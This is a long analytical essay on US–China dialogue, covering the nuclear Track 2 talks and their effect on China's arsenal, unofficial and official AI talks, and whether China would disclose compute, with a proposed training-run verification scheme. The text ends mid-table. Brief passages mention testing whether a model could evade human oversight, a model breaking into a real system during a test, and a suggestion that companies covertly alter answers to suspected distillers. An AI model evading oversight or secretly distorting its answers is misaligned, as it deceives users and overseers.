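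Zhao's account of how China made the decision is the best evidence that the talks could not affect it. Xi dealt directly with the missile force, secrecy rules kept many experts out of the discussion, and Xi's personal interest in a stronger arsenal overrode a modest expert debate around 2016 about whether to expand. Some senior civilians doubted the wisdom of building so many silos, but the military's view prevailed. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* reports Zhao's more recent observation that many top Chinese officials are also uninformed about nuclear strategy. One Chinese participant in the dialogue complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". The complaint was about official talks, but it is consistent with experts having little influence on Beijing.

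This argument is strongest for the period after 2012. Participants were less cut off from China's leaders in 2008, when they knew about the leaders' review of the no-first-use policy and could report its result. The argument also applies only to Beijing. Even if Chinese experts had no influence on Xi, their warnings could have changed American plans.

The Americans got a fairly accurate account of Chinese experts' fears from the talks, but the talks were a poor guide to what Xi would do about them. The claim of deliberate deception has the least support. Minutes of the leadership's discussions, or testimony from a missile officer who attended the meetings, could change that judgment.

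### Why the size of the arsenal cannot settle the question

The effect of the dialogue is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If China would have had 800 warheads by now without the dialogue, its 620 are evidence of success. If it would have had 620 anyway, the dialogue made no difference to the total, and if it would have had 500, the dialogue made matters worse. China's current arsenal is consistent with all three cases, and nobody can observe how it would have grown if the dialogue had not taken place from 2004 to 2019.

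The timing of the buildup doesn't show whether the dialogue restrained China. China's arsenal stayed fairly small for most of the dialogue's life, and construction of the silos began in the same month that the Pentagon formally ended the series, which a supporter could read as evidence of restraint. But the arsenal had also been small for decades before 2004, and preparations for the silo fields must have begun before the funding formally ended. To claim that China's expansion shows the talks failed is also to assume that the dialogue caused whatever happened during or after it.

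The Cold War is another reason for caution, because it shows that a buildup can continue for a long time alongside talks that later prove useful. The Soviet stockpile grew rapidly after American and Soviet scientists began meeting at Pugwash in 1957, and it was still growing in 1972. Few people regard that growth as proof that the scientists' talks failed, because the two governments signed the ABM Treaty that year.

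A narrower test is whether the dialogue helped Americans foresee the buildup. Santoro and Gromoll compare the dialogue to a "canary in the cage" that could detect issues of special concern to China. It partly met that standard because the Americans knew that growth was possible and which American weapons Chinese experts would blame for it. They did not learn that Chinese leaders had ordered an expansion, how large it would be or when it would start. Better attendance or franker discussion would have helped only if a participant had known this and been willing to say it.

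Specific decisions are more useful evidence than the total number of warheads. Chinese participants said that American objections had made them more confident about putting nuclear and conventional missiles together, which was an effect of the dialogue, though not the one the Americans wanted. No participant has given a similar account of the decision to build the silos. Testimony from a Chinese official who recalled reading a report from one of the meetings before approving the silos would be better evidence than any warhead estimate.

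## Nuclear dialogue institutions and people in US–China AI talks

The nuclear dialogues' influence on unofficial US–China AI talks is easier to trace than any effect on China's arsenal. The AI talks use many of the same methods and involve a few of the same people and institutions. They overlap more in methods than in people, because several leading participants in the AI talks came from cybersecurity, wargaming or the study of US–China relations.

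### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented AI series began in October 2019. Its organizers are the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to the South China Morning Post, its first leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026. That is about two a year, somewhat more than the Pentagon-funded nuclear dialogue held.

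The organizers avoided two problems that had hurt the nuclear series. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund the talks, so neither government can end them by cutting off funds. The teams also meet in third countries, so the Chinese participants don't need American visas, though they probably still need permission from Beijing.

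The dialogue is privately funded but has ties to both governments. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, report that both think tanks invited official observers and sent summaries to government departments. Xiao and Zhu call the project Track 2, but if serving officials joined the discussion in some rounds, those rounds were closer to Track 1.5.

### Who moved from nuclear weapons to AI

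Yao Yunzhu, the retired PLA general who wrote the fullest Chinese account of the nuclear dialogue, is a member of CISS's academic committee, according to APLN's *Yunzhu YAO*. IISS, Peking University's *YAO Yunzhu* (2025) also lists her as senior consultant to the secretariat of the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing. She has warned that robots could save soldiers' lives but also make war easier, Huang reported in the South China Morning Post. CISS can consult her, but her committee post doesn't show that she attended the AI talks, and her APLN profile doesn't mention the Brookings dialogue.

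Zhang Tuosheng is a second link. China-US Focus lists him as a principal researcher at the Grandview Institution and a member of the same CISS committee. Grandview was a partner in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's Beijing talks on accidental and unauthorized nuclear use, which also covered AI. CUSEF (2025), a foundation that supports US–China exchanges, describes another dialogue that Grandview held in Beijing in December 2025 with Inter Mediate, a British mediation group. Its agenda included traditional nuclear deterrence and the effect of AI on nuclear security. Grandview is a stronger institutional link than CISS because it has organized talks in which the same participants discussed both subjects.

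On the American side, Colin Kahl was leading the Brookings delegation by January 2025. He had been undersecretary of defense for policy, a job that includes nuclear policy, but this doesn't show that he took part in nuclear dialogues with China. His colleague David Edelman recalled in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that he had spent years in a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity. Jacquelyn Schneider directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese participants, studies cyberspace governance.

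At a public event in January 2025, Lu said that states had agreed on responsible behavior in cyberspace but could not easily verify compliance and ended up accusing one another of violations (Brookings, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, 2025). He thought AI safety was a better place to start because it was more technical and neither country wanted to lose control of its systems.

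### The methods that came with them

The AI dialogues kept almost the same rule as the nuclear ones, that participants take part in a private capacity. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings dialogue, said that the teams met for a few years before publishing anything, and that side conversations and dinners helped build trust. Edelman thinks such talks are useful because governments can deny any connection with the results.

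Before the early rounds, each team also circulated memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones described the ways an AI system can fail. If American officers believe that the PLA doesn't understand these failures and will deploy unsafe weapons, they may cut corners on safety to keep up. Chinese officers can reason the same way about the Americans. A memo showing that the other side's experts understand the dangers weakens this reason to rush, although it can't show what their military will do.

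The AI glossary has the clearest link to nuclear diplomacy. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, said the teams took encouragement from the glossary that the five recognized nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. That official document became a model for the unofficial work on AI, and Chinese participants say the unofficial US–China nuclear glossary of 2008 had helped bring it about.

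The first six terms the AI teams discussed included lethality, autonomous weapons and the ways people and machines work together. Xiao and Zhu reported a "consensus on 25 terms" in April 2024. That same month, Brookings said the teams had compared the definitions each government's agencies had published for the first six terms, and had not sought shared ones. The teams most likely agreed on what each government meant, without choosing a single meaning. China Daily quoted Dong Ting of CISS describing the aim similarly: "It's about understanding why we define things differently."

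The AI discussions drew on nuclear theory as well as the methods of the nuclear dialogues. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written after Biden and Xi agreed to official AI talks in November 2023, put military uses first. It defined US–China strategic stability as "a state of mutual vulnerability", which Washington had long declined to acknowledge publicly. In the 2026 CISS collection, Qi Haotian warns that AI could help the stronger country find the weaker one's nuclear forces, and that the weaker country might then have to "use it or lose it". Qi's remedies include a mutual no-first-use pledge. Chinese experts had requested this pledge throughout the nuclear dialogue, so the dispute over it has continued in the discussion of AI.

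### An accident between Green-Land and Blue-Land

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes an exercise from a separate dialogue series, which took up AI around 2018. The article doesn't name the organizer, so any link to the nuclear dialogue is unknown. One American participant was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

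In the exercise, a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. An algorithm's mistake caused the attack, which the country that fired the weapon had not intended. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases.

1. **Initiation:** Green-Land's algorithm makes an error.
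2. **Action:** The weapon hits Blue-Land's plane.
3. **Effect:** Blue-Land's pilot dies.
4. **Response:** Green-Land says it was an accident, and Blue-Land has to decide whether to believe it.

The participants quickly recognized that between countries as hostile as the United States and China, nobody would believe a government that called its attack an accident, because a government that had attacked deliberately would say the same. A public promise to use AI responsibly would not help Green-Land either, since it could have made that promise whatever it intended.

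Green-Land would need evidence from before the accident, such as records of how it tested the weapon and how often the weapon failed. Blue-Land would also want a credible investigation afterwards, and assurance that Green-Land would not use the weapon again until it fixed the fault. But neither the United States nor China would let the other's investigators take charge. The group therefore drafted standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents, which the Americans hoped to complete in Thailand in May 2024.

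A former US official said that the exercise was an "eye-opener" for the Chinese, who had wanted to discuss general principles. DefenseScoop quotes no Chinese participant confirming this. Discussing details could also cause friction. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, one Chinese official suggested a 75 percent safety level. The Americans objected to the 25 percent risk of an accident, and he asked whether the harm would be "One dead American?" The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking.

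The Brookings–Tsinghua games also hid the countries' identities. Jacquelyn Schneider wrote some of the scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most. The scenarios included autonomous weapons, systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise battlefield commanders. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

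Mixing American and Chinese players on a team encourages them to solve a shared problem, but it gives little evidence of how either government would act alone. In the nuclear dialogue's North Korea exercise, the Chinese players were reluctant to speak for China, and a mixed team would probably not have revealed this.

### What the participants say they achieved

By 2026 the participants were making fairly modest claims about the dialogue. On Brookings' podcast, Ryan Hass, a participant who had earlier worked on China policy in government, called its progress "very jagged", with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing. He and Edelman said that mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, had kept the talks going. Xiao and colleagues list three terminology reports and other project reports among the results, and say that understanding of key issues has deepened.

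Some of this work is public. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* dates the glossary to August 2024 and its latest update to January 2026. Sisson's paper includes signed responses by Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian, so readers can see where members of the two delegations agree. But the summaries sent to governments are not public, and outsiders can't tell whether officials used them.

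The participants' most ambitious claim, which Kahl made at the January 2025 event, is that the 2024 leaders' statement on human control of nuclear weapons endorsed a principle that had emerged from the dialogue. Brookings had published the teams' common understanding seven months before the leaders' statement, so the experts did not simply adopt the leaders' position. But CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) attributes the agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy". The agreement may have come mostly from official negotiations, with the dialogue helping officials see that both sides could accept the principle.

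An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting similarly said that AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the November 2023 summit without Track 2 talks, which had made officials comfortable with the subject. Siddiqui (2025) says only that unofficial talks "complemented" official initiatives, which is easier to defend.

The first official AI meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, is evidence against the unofficial dialogues having a large effect. Brookings and Tsinghua had held nine rounds of dialogue by then, yet Hass called the meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The dialogue may have helped bring AI to the leaders' attention, but it did not ensure that officials were ready to discuss it.

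### Experience with governments against knowledge of AI

Experience in security policy helps people turn general worries into measures a government could take. Kahl's response to Sisson proposes advance notice of exercises involving drone swarms and a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command systems. He also suggests ways to verify messages on crisis lines, so that neither government mistakes a faked voice for a real one. These resemble measures from nuclear diplomacy, but Kahl recognizes that an outside observer can hardly tell a drone that runs AI software from one that doesn't, and that the openness needed to prove which it is could expose military secrets.

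The same background can narrow the agenda. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China to rate 12 topics for an official AI safety dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Six people involved in Track 2 talks or AI safety were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The officials may have been right, since the governments had already reached an agreement on nuclear risk, and they may also have preferred what they knew. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so it can't separate these explanations.

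Discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks, show why technical knowledge matters. In January 2025, Lu said he did not believe the existing technical path would lead to AGI. Xiao Qian added that Chinese experts disagreed fiercely about this. Xiao (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the heads of two Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have begun to discuss AGI publicly. An American who had heard only Lu's view could have badly underestimated Chinese developers' interest in AGI.

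A participant in several exchanges also reports in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* that the two sides understand "AI safety" very differently. Kimmel explains that "secure and controllable" AI can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. The glossary's first six terms concerned weapons and how people operate them, so they did not address this difference.

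### How the scientists' dialogues differ

The Safe AI Forum convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together AI experts mainly from China and Western countries. According to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, is closely involved. The first three meetings produced joint statements expressing strong concern about AI risks. IAPS also notes that some people from companies signed the Beijing meeting's statement.

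| Talks | Participants | Main subject | Reported link to nuclear dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Security scholars, former officials and some technology specialists | Military AI | Nuclear specialists on CISS's academic committee; a nuclear glossary as precedent |
| Grandview–Inter Mediate | Experts on strategic security | Nuclear deterrence and AI's effects on it | Grandview also works with the Nuclear Threat Initiative |
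| Series that met in Thailand | Former US officials and Chinese experts | Testing military AI and investigating accidents | None |
| IDAIS | Mainly AI scientists | Risks from advanced AI | None |

These are only some of the talks. Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, which counted 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. He does not say how many of them are between China and the United States alone. Some Chinese institutions hold separate talks with Europeans. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes four such dialogues in 2024 and 2025, organized with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group.

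The scientists can better judge whether a test would detect a dangerous model or whether a proposed safeguard would work, while the security specialists know more about how a general or a foreign ministry would react. Scientists can issue a joint statement identifying a danger without committing any government to act on it, and former officials can negotiate careful wording for a safeguard that doesn't work.

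The security dialogues have some ties to companies. Meserole now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, and the guests on CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026), a podcast about Track 2 talks, included a research director from Alibaba. The published accounts don't show whether engineers who build the most advanced models attend the dialogues regularly.

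Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments make policy and manage crises. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China about risk. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that official delegations pair senior officials with technical experts, and that the two countries pursue a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms control agreement.

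Unofficial dialogues could try the same mix of people before the governments do. In an exercise like Green-Land and Blue-Land, an engineer could say whether test records would reveal the fault, and a former commander could say whether they would persuade anyone during a crisis. But Xiao warns that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become increasingly limited, and that experts need to know that taking part won't make future travel harder. The nuclear dialogue had the same problem with officers and weapons scientists.

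## Whether China would disclose AI computing power and capabilities

Engineers who joined these dialogues would know things that their employers and governments want to keep secret. The closest AI counterpart to China's warhead total is compute (chips and processing power), but each country might ask the other about much more than compute.

| Kind of information | Example | What a rival could do with it |
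|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | How many advanced chips a company has, and who sold them | Cut off the supply |
| Data center locations | Where a company trains its models, at home or abroad | Put pressure on the operator, or attack the site in a war |
| Training runs | The data, chips and time behind one model | Copy the method, or find evidence of wrongdoing |
| Test results | How well a model finds flaws in software | Prepare defenses, or exploit weaknesses |
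| Safety methods | How a developer tests a model before release | Make its own models safer |
| Incidents | A model that broke into a real system during a test | Exploit the same fault |

### What secrecy about chips protects

China hides its warhead total partly so that an attacker who has found some of the warheads can't work out how many remain. China doesn't need to protect its chips this way in peacetime, when the main threat to its supply of advanced chips is American export law.

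But the same subtraction can expose a supply route. Suppose a Chinese company declares 100,000 advanced chips. American license records account for 60,000, and Chinese factories could have made another 15,000. The remaining 25,000 must have come through channels that Washington has not closed. If investigators have traced 5,000 of those, they know they have missed 20,000.

If most of China's chips arrived legally, disclosing its total computing power would reveal less. Since January 2026 the United States has considered licenses to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The conditions include third-party testing in the United States and checks on customers and remote users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Washington therefore already knows something about the chips China buys legally, so keeping the total secret mainly hides the others.

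Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* describes a report that Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, trained its July 2026 model on advanced Nvidia chips in two other Chinese firms' data centers. US rules bar the sale of these chips to Chinese companies, and Chinese policy blocks their import. A company that declared them could therefore get into trouble with both governments, so Beijing may not have an accurate total to disclose even if it wanted to.

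The American rule of November 19, 2026 gives Chinese companies a reason to hide rented chips too. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said in July that Moonshot was using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, when renting them was apparently still legal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip power in US export rules. An Nvidia H100 rates about 16,000, so roughly 750 would reach the threshold.

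The rule depends on what the supplier knows, so a Chinese company that named its foreign data center would make it harder for the supplier to claim ignorance. Operators already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Disclosing past use is also risky because the rule makes claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal, though Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. Disclosing data centers abroad is therefore more sensitive than disclosing those in China, which Washington cannot regulate directly.

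### How training methods became evidence

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). According to CyberScoop, the agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes them as saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

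The accusation makes it riskier for Chinese developers to describe their training data. It also gives them a reason not to publish costs, since critics can dispute any figure they release. For its V3 model, DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, at a cost of $5.576 million, or $2 per chip-hour (*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026)). The agencies objected that this cost left out data DeepSeek had obtained through distillation.

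CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* describes the Chinese ministry's first reply to accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models. The ministry denied the accusations but also argued that distillation was common in both countries. That argument would make an admission less embarrassing, but any company that admitted to distillation would contradict the ministry. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the accusations suggest that future US controls will target models and algorithms more directly. If so, Chinese companies will have the same reason to hide their methods as they have to hide their chips.

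### What Chinese developers publish anyway

Even so, Chinese AI companies are far more open than China's nuclear forces. Luong (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Two Loops* that most of them publish their source code and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and measure what the model does without China's permission, whereas nuclear inspectors have never had comparable access.

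The companies also publish long technical papers. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active at a time, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (fragments of text). It also estimates that the model trails the best models by about three to six months. The Kimi K3 report is 47 pages long, and codepointer notes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that Moonshot released code for several of its main techniques.

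These figures can be used to estimate how much computation went into a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For V4-Pro this gives about 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), three times the figure for V3. The estimate leaves out later training stages and failed experiments, and it doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek owns.

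DeepSeek has become less open about training. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. DeepSeek's first three entries met six criteria each, and the next three met five, four and three. The number met by Alibaba's Qwen models fell from five to three, then returned to five.

The fall in DeepSeek's scores could reflect fear of US controls, but Western developers had similar scores. Microsoft's Phi models rose from five to nine and then dropped to three, and Google's Gemma models never scored above five. The criteria were also strict. Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for compute used in the final training run, and some developers published their chip-hours but got no credit because they gave too little detail.

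Companies may find it easier to name chips they could have bought legally. DeepSeek named the H800, which Nvidia designed for China under earlier US rules. Moonshot's 2025 model used the same chip, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025).

Chinese regulators publish little about individual companies' compute. The internet regulator lists registered AI services and their developers. The industry ministry publishes national totals for computing power, which China has never done for warheads, but the totals don't show who has which chips. State media prefer to advertise how widely people use Chinese models. In April 2026, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported more than 10 billion downloads of them.

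### Why a developer that is close behind advertises

A nuclear arsenal can deter an enemy who is merely unsure what would survive an attack, but a company can't earn money from an AI model unless customers know what it can do. A developer a few months behind the leader has good reason to show how small the gap is, especially if its model is cheaper.

A shortage of chips adds to this incentive. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that releasing weights lets a company like Moonshot spread its influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 and said demand had almost reached the limit of its computing capacity. Moonshot did not disclose how many chips it had.

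Investors may eventually learn more from such companies than diplomats do. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) reports that Moonshot is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Buyers would want to know whether the company can get enough chips and whether US sanctions could stop it.

These are the best reasons to doubt that the nuclear record predicts China's behavior on AI. But they apply mainly to products, because a company can keep a stronger model for itself and a military doesn't need to attract customers.

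### American secrecy

The United States would also find disclosure difficult. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found that the average transparency score of leading AI companies had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and that they were most secretive about training data, compute and how people use their models. New criteria and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI may explain part of the fall. OpenAI gave the chip-hours for its open-weight model gpt-oss, but *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists no number of chips for it.

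Washington restricts access to some of the most capable models. Anthropic did not release its Mythos model to the public in April 2026 because the model had found many previously unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In July the US government was still limiting a later version to approved American users. The September advisory suggested that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. If companies did this, a Chinese researcher testing an American model could not be sure that its answers were genuine.

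China needs to protect its supply of chips, while the United States sets the supply rules and mainly wants to protect its models and methods. If both countries published their chip totals, China would expose its supply routes and lose much more than American companies would. The United States would probably lose more if both published their training methods. Any exchange would therefore start an argument about what counts as equal, as warhead numbers did.

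### A narrow check on compute

Some AI safety advocates want the two countries to declare their compute and pause training by 2029. Kimmel, the former American diplomat, thinks China may see such proposals as covert attempts to contain its rise. A narrower agreement might have a better chance, because Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue were more receptive to checks on specific items than to general openness.

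The two governments could agree only to notify each other of training runs above 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which Trump later revoked, used that threshold for companies reporting to the US government. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, such a run would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months and need roughly 45 megawatts of power.

1. Each country declares every data center that could finish such a run in three months.
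2. The other country uses satellite images and electricity data to look for large sites missing from the list.
3. During a declared run, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals and keeps a sealed log of the work.
4. Inspectors choose one interval at random and repeat part of it. If they get the same result, the log is probably accurate.

The last step is easier if training gives exactly the same result every time, which it usually doesn't. DeepSeek built software for V4 that makes training repeatable to the last digit to help engineers find faults, and this would also help an inspector.

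A simple calculation can expose some false declarations. By the rule of thumb, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Over the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second, below the H800's maximum of about 2,000 trillion. If DeepSeek had claimed only a tenth of those hours, each chip would have had to exceed that maximum. But the calculation can't detect a training run that nobody declared.

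The check would show the other country where the largest data centers were and roughly how many chips they held. Serial numbers would be much more sensitive because they could help investigators trace a chip to its first buyer. Inspectors from a neutral country could report only whether a training run had passed the threshold. China would still want a promise that nothing the inspectors saw would reach American export investigators, and it would have reason to doubt such a promise after the Cox Report.

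A developer could evade the check in several ways.

- **Using chips abroad:** A Chinese company can rent them or buy them through a subsidiary. Quartz (2026) describes a US dispute over whether Chinese companies obtained advanced Nvidia chips this way in countries such as Malaysia.
- **Splitting the run:** Thirty-two sites with 1,000 chips each would need less than 1.5 megawatts apiece and would be easy to miss. Splitting a run slows it down, but Moonshot reportedly had to link small servers in different data centers to train Kimi K3. The November rule counts linked data centers together, so American regulators already expect this.
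- **Mislabeling the work:** An operator could describe training as serving customers, and inspectors would need access to the chips or their records to find out.
- **Needing less compute:** V4-Pro's main training run was about a tenth of the threshold, so DeepSeek would not have had to report it, although it placed the model only months behind the best. Distillation can reduce the computation further.

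The last problem is the most serious because it would exist even if neither country cheated. A compute check could confirm that a country was not secretly conducting an enormous training run, but it would be a poor measure of what that country's AI could do.

### Talks that don't need secrets

Other subjects require no inspectors. In *Topics for track IIs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that experts could discuss without revealing how capable their country's military or dual-use AI was. They warn that from such a disclosure a rival could learn how to compete, learn which weaknesses to attack, or lose the uncertainty that had kept it cautious. The last of these risks is very close to the Chinese argument for hiding warheads.

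Experts could accidentally reveal what companies can already do, for example by discussing where those companies are investing in research. Guest and Williams are less sure whether disclosure would speed up a race to build better AI. In one formal model they cite, more information made a race more dangerous, but in a later model it did so only when a small lead greatly improved the chance of winning.

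Their list of safer subjects includes how to assess a model before release, how outside auditors should work, and which uses of AI both countries should rule out. Technical experts could discuss how to detect unusual behavior by a model, or how to test whether a model could evade human oversight. Some safety methods are less suitable for discussion. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to control but also more useful to a rival's military.

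Similar subjects ranked highly in Kimmel's survey. When he combined the ratings for feasibility and value, the leading topics included misuse by groups outside government, controls on models that could assist with biology, and AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Neither country wants terrorists to have such help, regardless of how it views the other's chip supply.

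Both sides can benefit from these talks without trusting each other. MacCarthy and Schonander favor "parallel" action, an idea they credit to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which neither country makes its safety measures depend on the other's. For example, if a Chinese laboratory adopts a better test for dangerous biological knowledge, Americans are safer even if Washington gave nothing in return.

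A developer could describe an excellent test and never run it. Outsiders can partly make up for this weakness by running the test themselves on models with published weights, which include most of China's leading models. They can't do this with a closed American model unless the company gives them access.

### From easiest to hardest to disclose

This ranking is a judgment from the incentives in late 2026.

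1. **Safety methods.** Sharing them costs little, and a country gains if its rival's models become safer.
2. **Test results for released models.** Developers already use them as advertising. Results on dangerous abilities are harder to share because they could lead to restrictions.
3. **Civilian incidents.** Both countries need to know about new kinds of failure, and a company can fix the fault before describing it. Embarrassment and legal blame are the main obstacles.
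4. **Training runs.** Companies have sometimes published chip-hours, and outsiders can estimate the total computation from other figures. Training data has become much more sensitive since the distillation accusations.
5. **Data center locations.** Large sites in China are hard to hide, but naming a rented site abroad could cost a Chinese company its access.
6. **Chip stocks.** A full inventory would expose supply routes to American investigators and illegal imports to Chinese ones. It would become easier to share if the United States relaxed its controls or Chinese factories could meet the demand.
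7. **Military and unreleased systems.** The nuclear argument applies most directly to military AI, because an enemy that knew a system's limits would know how to defeat it. Neither government has customers to impress with such systems, and looser chip controls would not make them any less secret.

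## Predictions from the nuclear record checked against AI talks since 2024

Official US–China talks on AI have so far kept to subjects that reveal little. American officials talk about exchanging testing methods and warnings about incidents. Neither government has announced any exchange about chip stocks or unreleased models.

### Meetings held and promises made

| Date | What took place | What the governments announced |
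|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2024 | Officials met in Geneva | No joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi met | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 13–15, 2026 | Trump and Xi met in Beijing | A future dialogue on AI between the governments |
| September 20, 2026 | Trade delegations discussed AI in New York | No separate result on AI |
| September 23–25, 2026 | Trump and Xi met in Washington | An AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
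| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen | An understanding on military AI, in the American account |

The two delegations in Geneva wanted to discuss different things. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, White House and State Department officials led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese delegation tried to get Washington to reverse its tightening limits on technology and proposed joint research projects on AI.

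That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with producing this statement. It adds that the governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. A month later, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but China did not specify a subject in its announcement. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to begin.

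The first exchange was part of trade talks between Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Days later, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "in November". In the White House version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), it is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the next exchange is due "by November". The Chinese text does not use the term "super intelligence", although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

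Neither government has said who will staff the incident channel or what will happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting. By early December no separate November session had been publicly confirmed, although the governments may count the leaders' own discussion as one.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

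Bessent may be right, but Beijing does not always confirm American descriptions of a summit. In May the White House said the presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but Arms Control Today noted that Chinese statements did not affirm this. By September, Xinhua's list included a milder version, that Iran should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. Beijing has not published its own wording on military AI, so outsiders have only an American official's account of what it accepted.

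### Five predictions

Someone who knew the nuclear history could have made five predictions about AI talks.

| Prediction | Nuclear precedent | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
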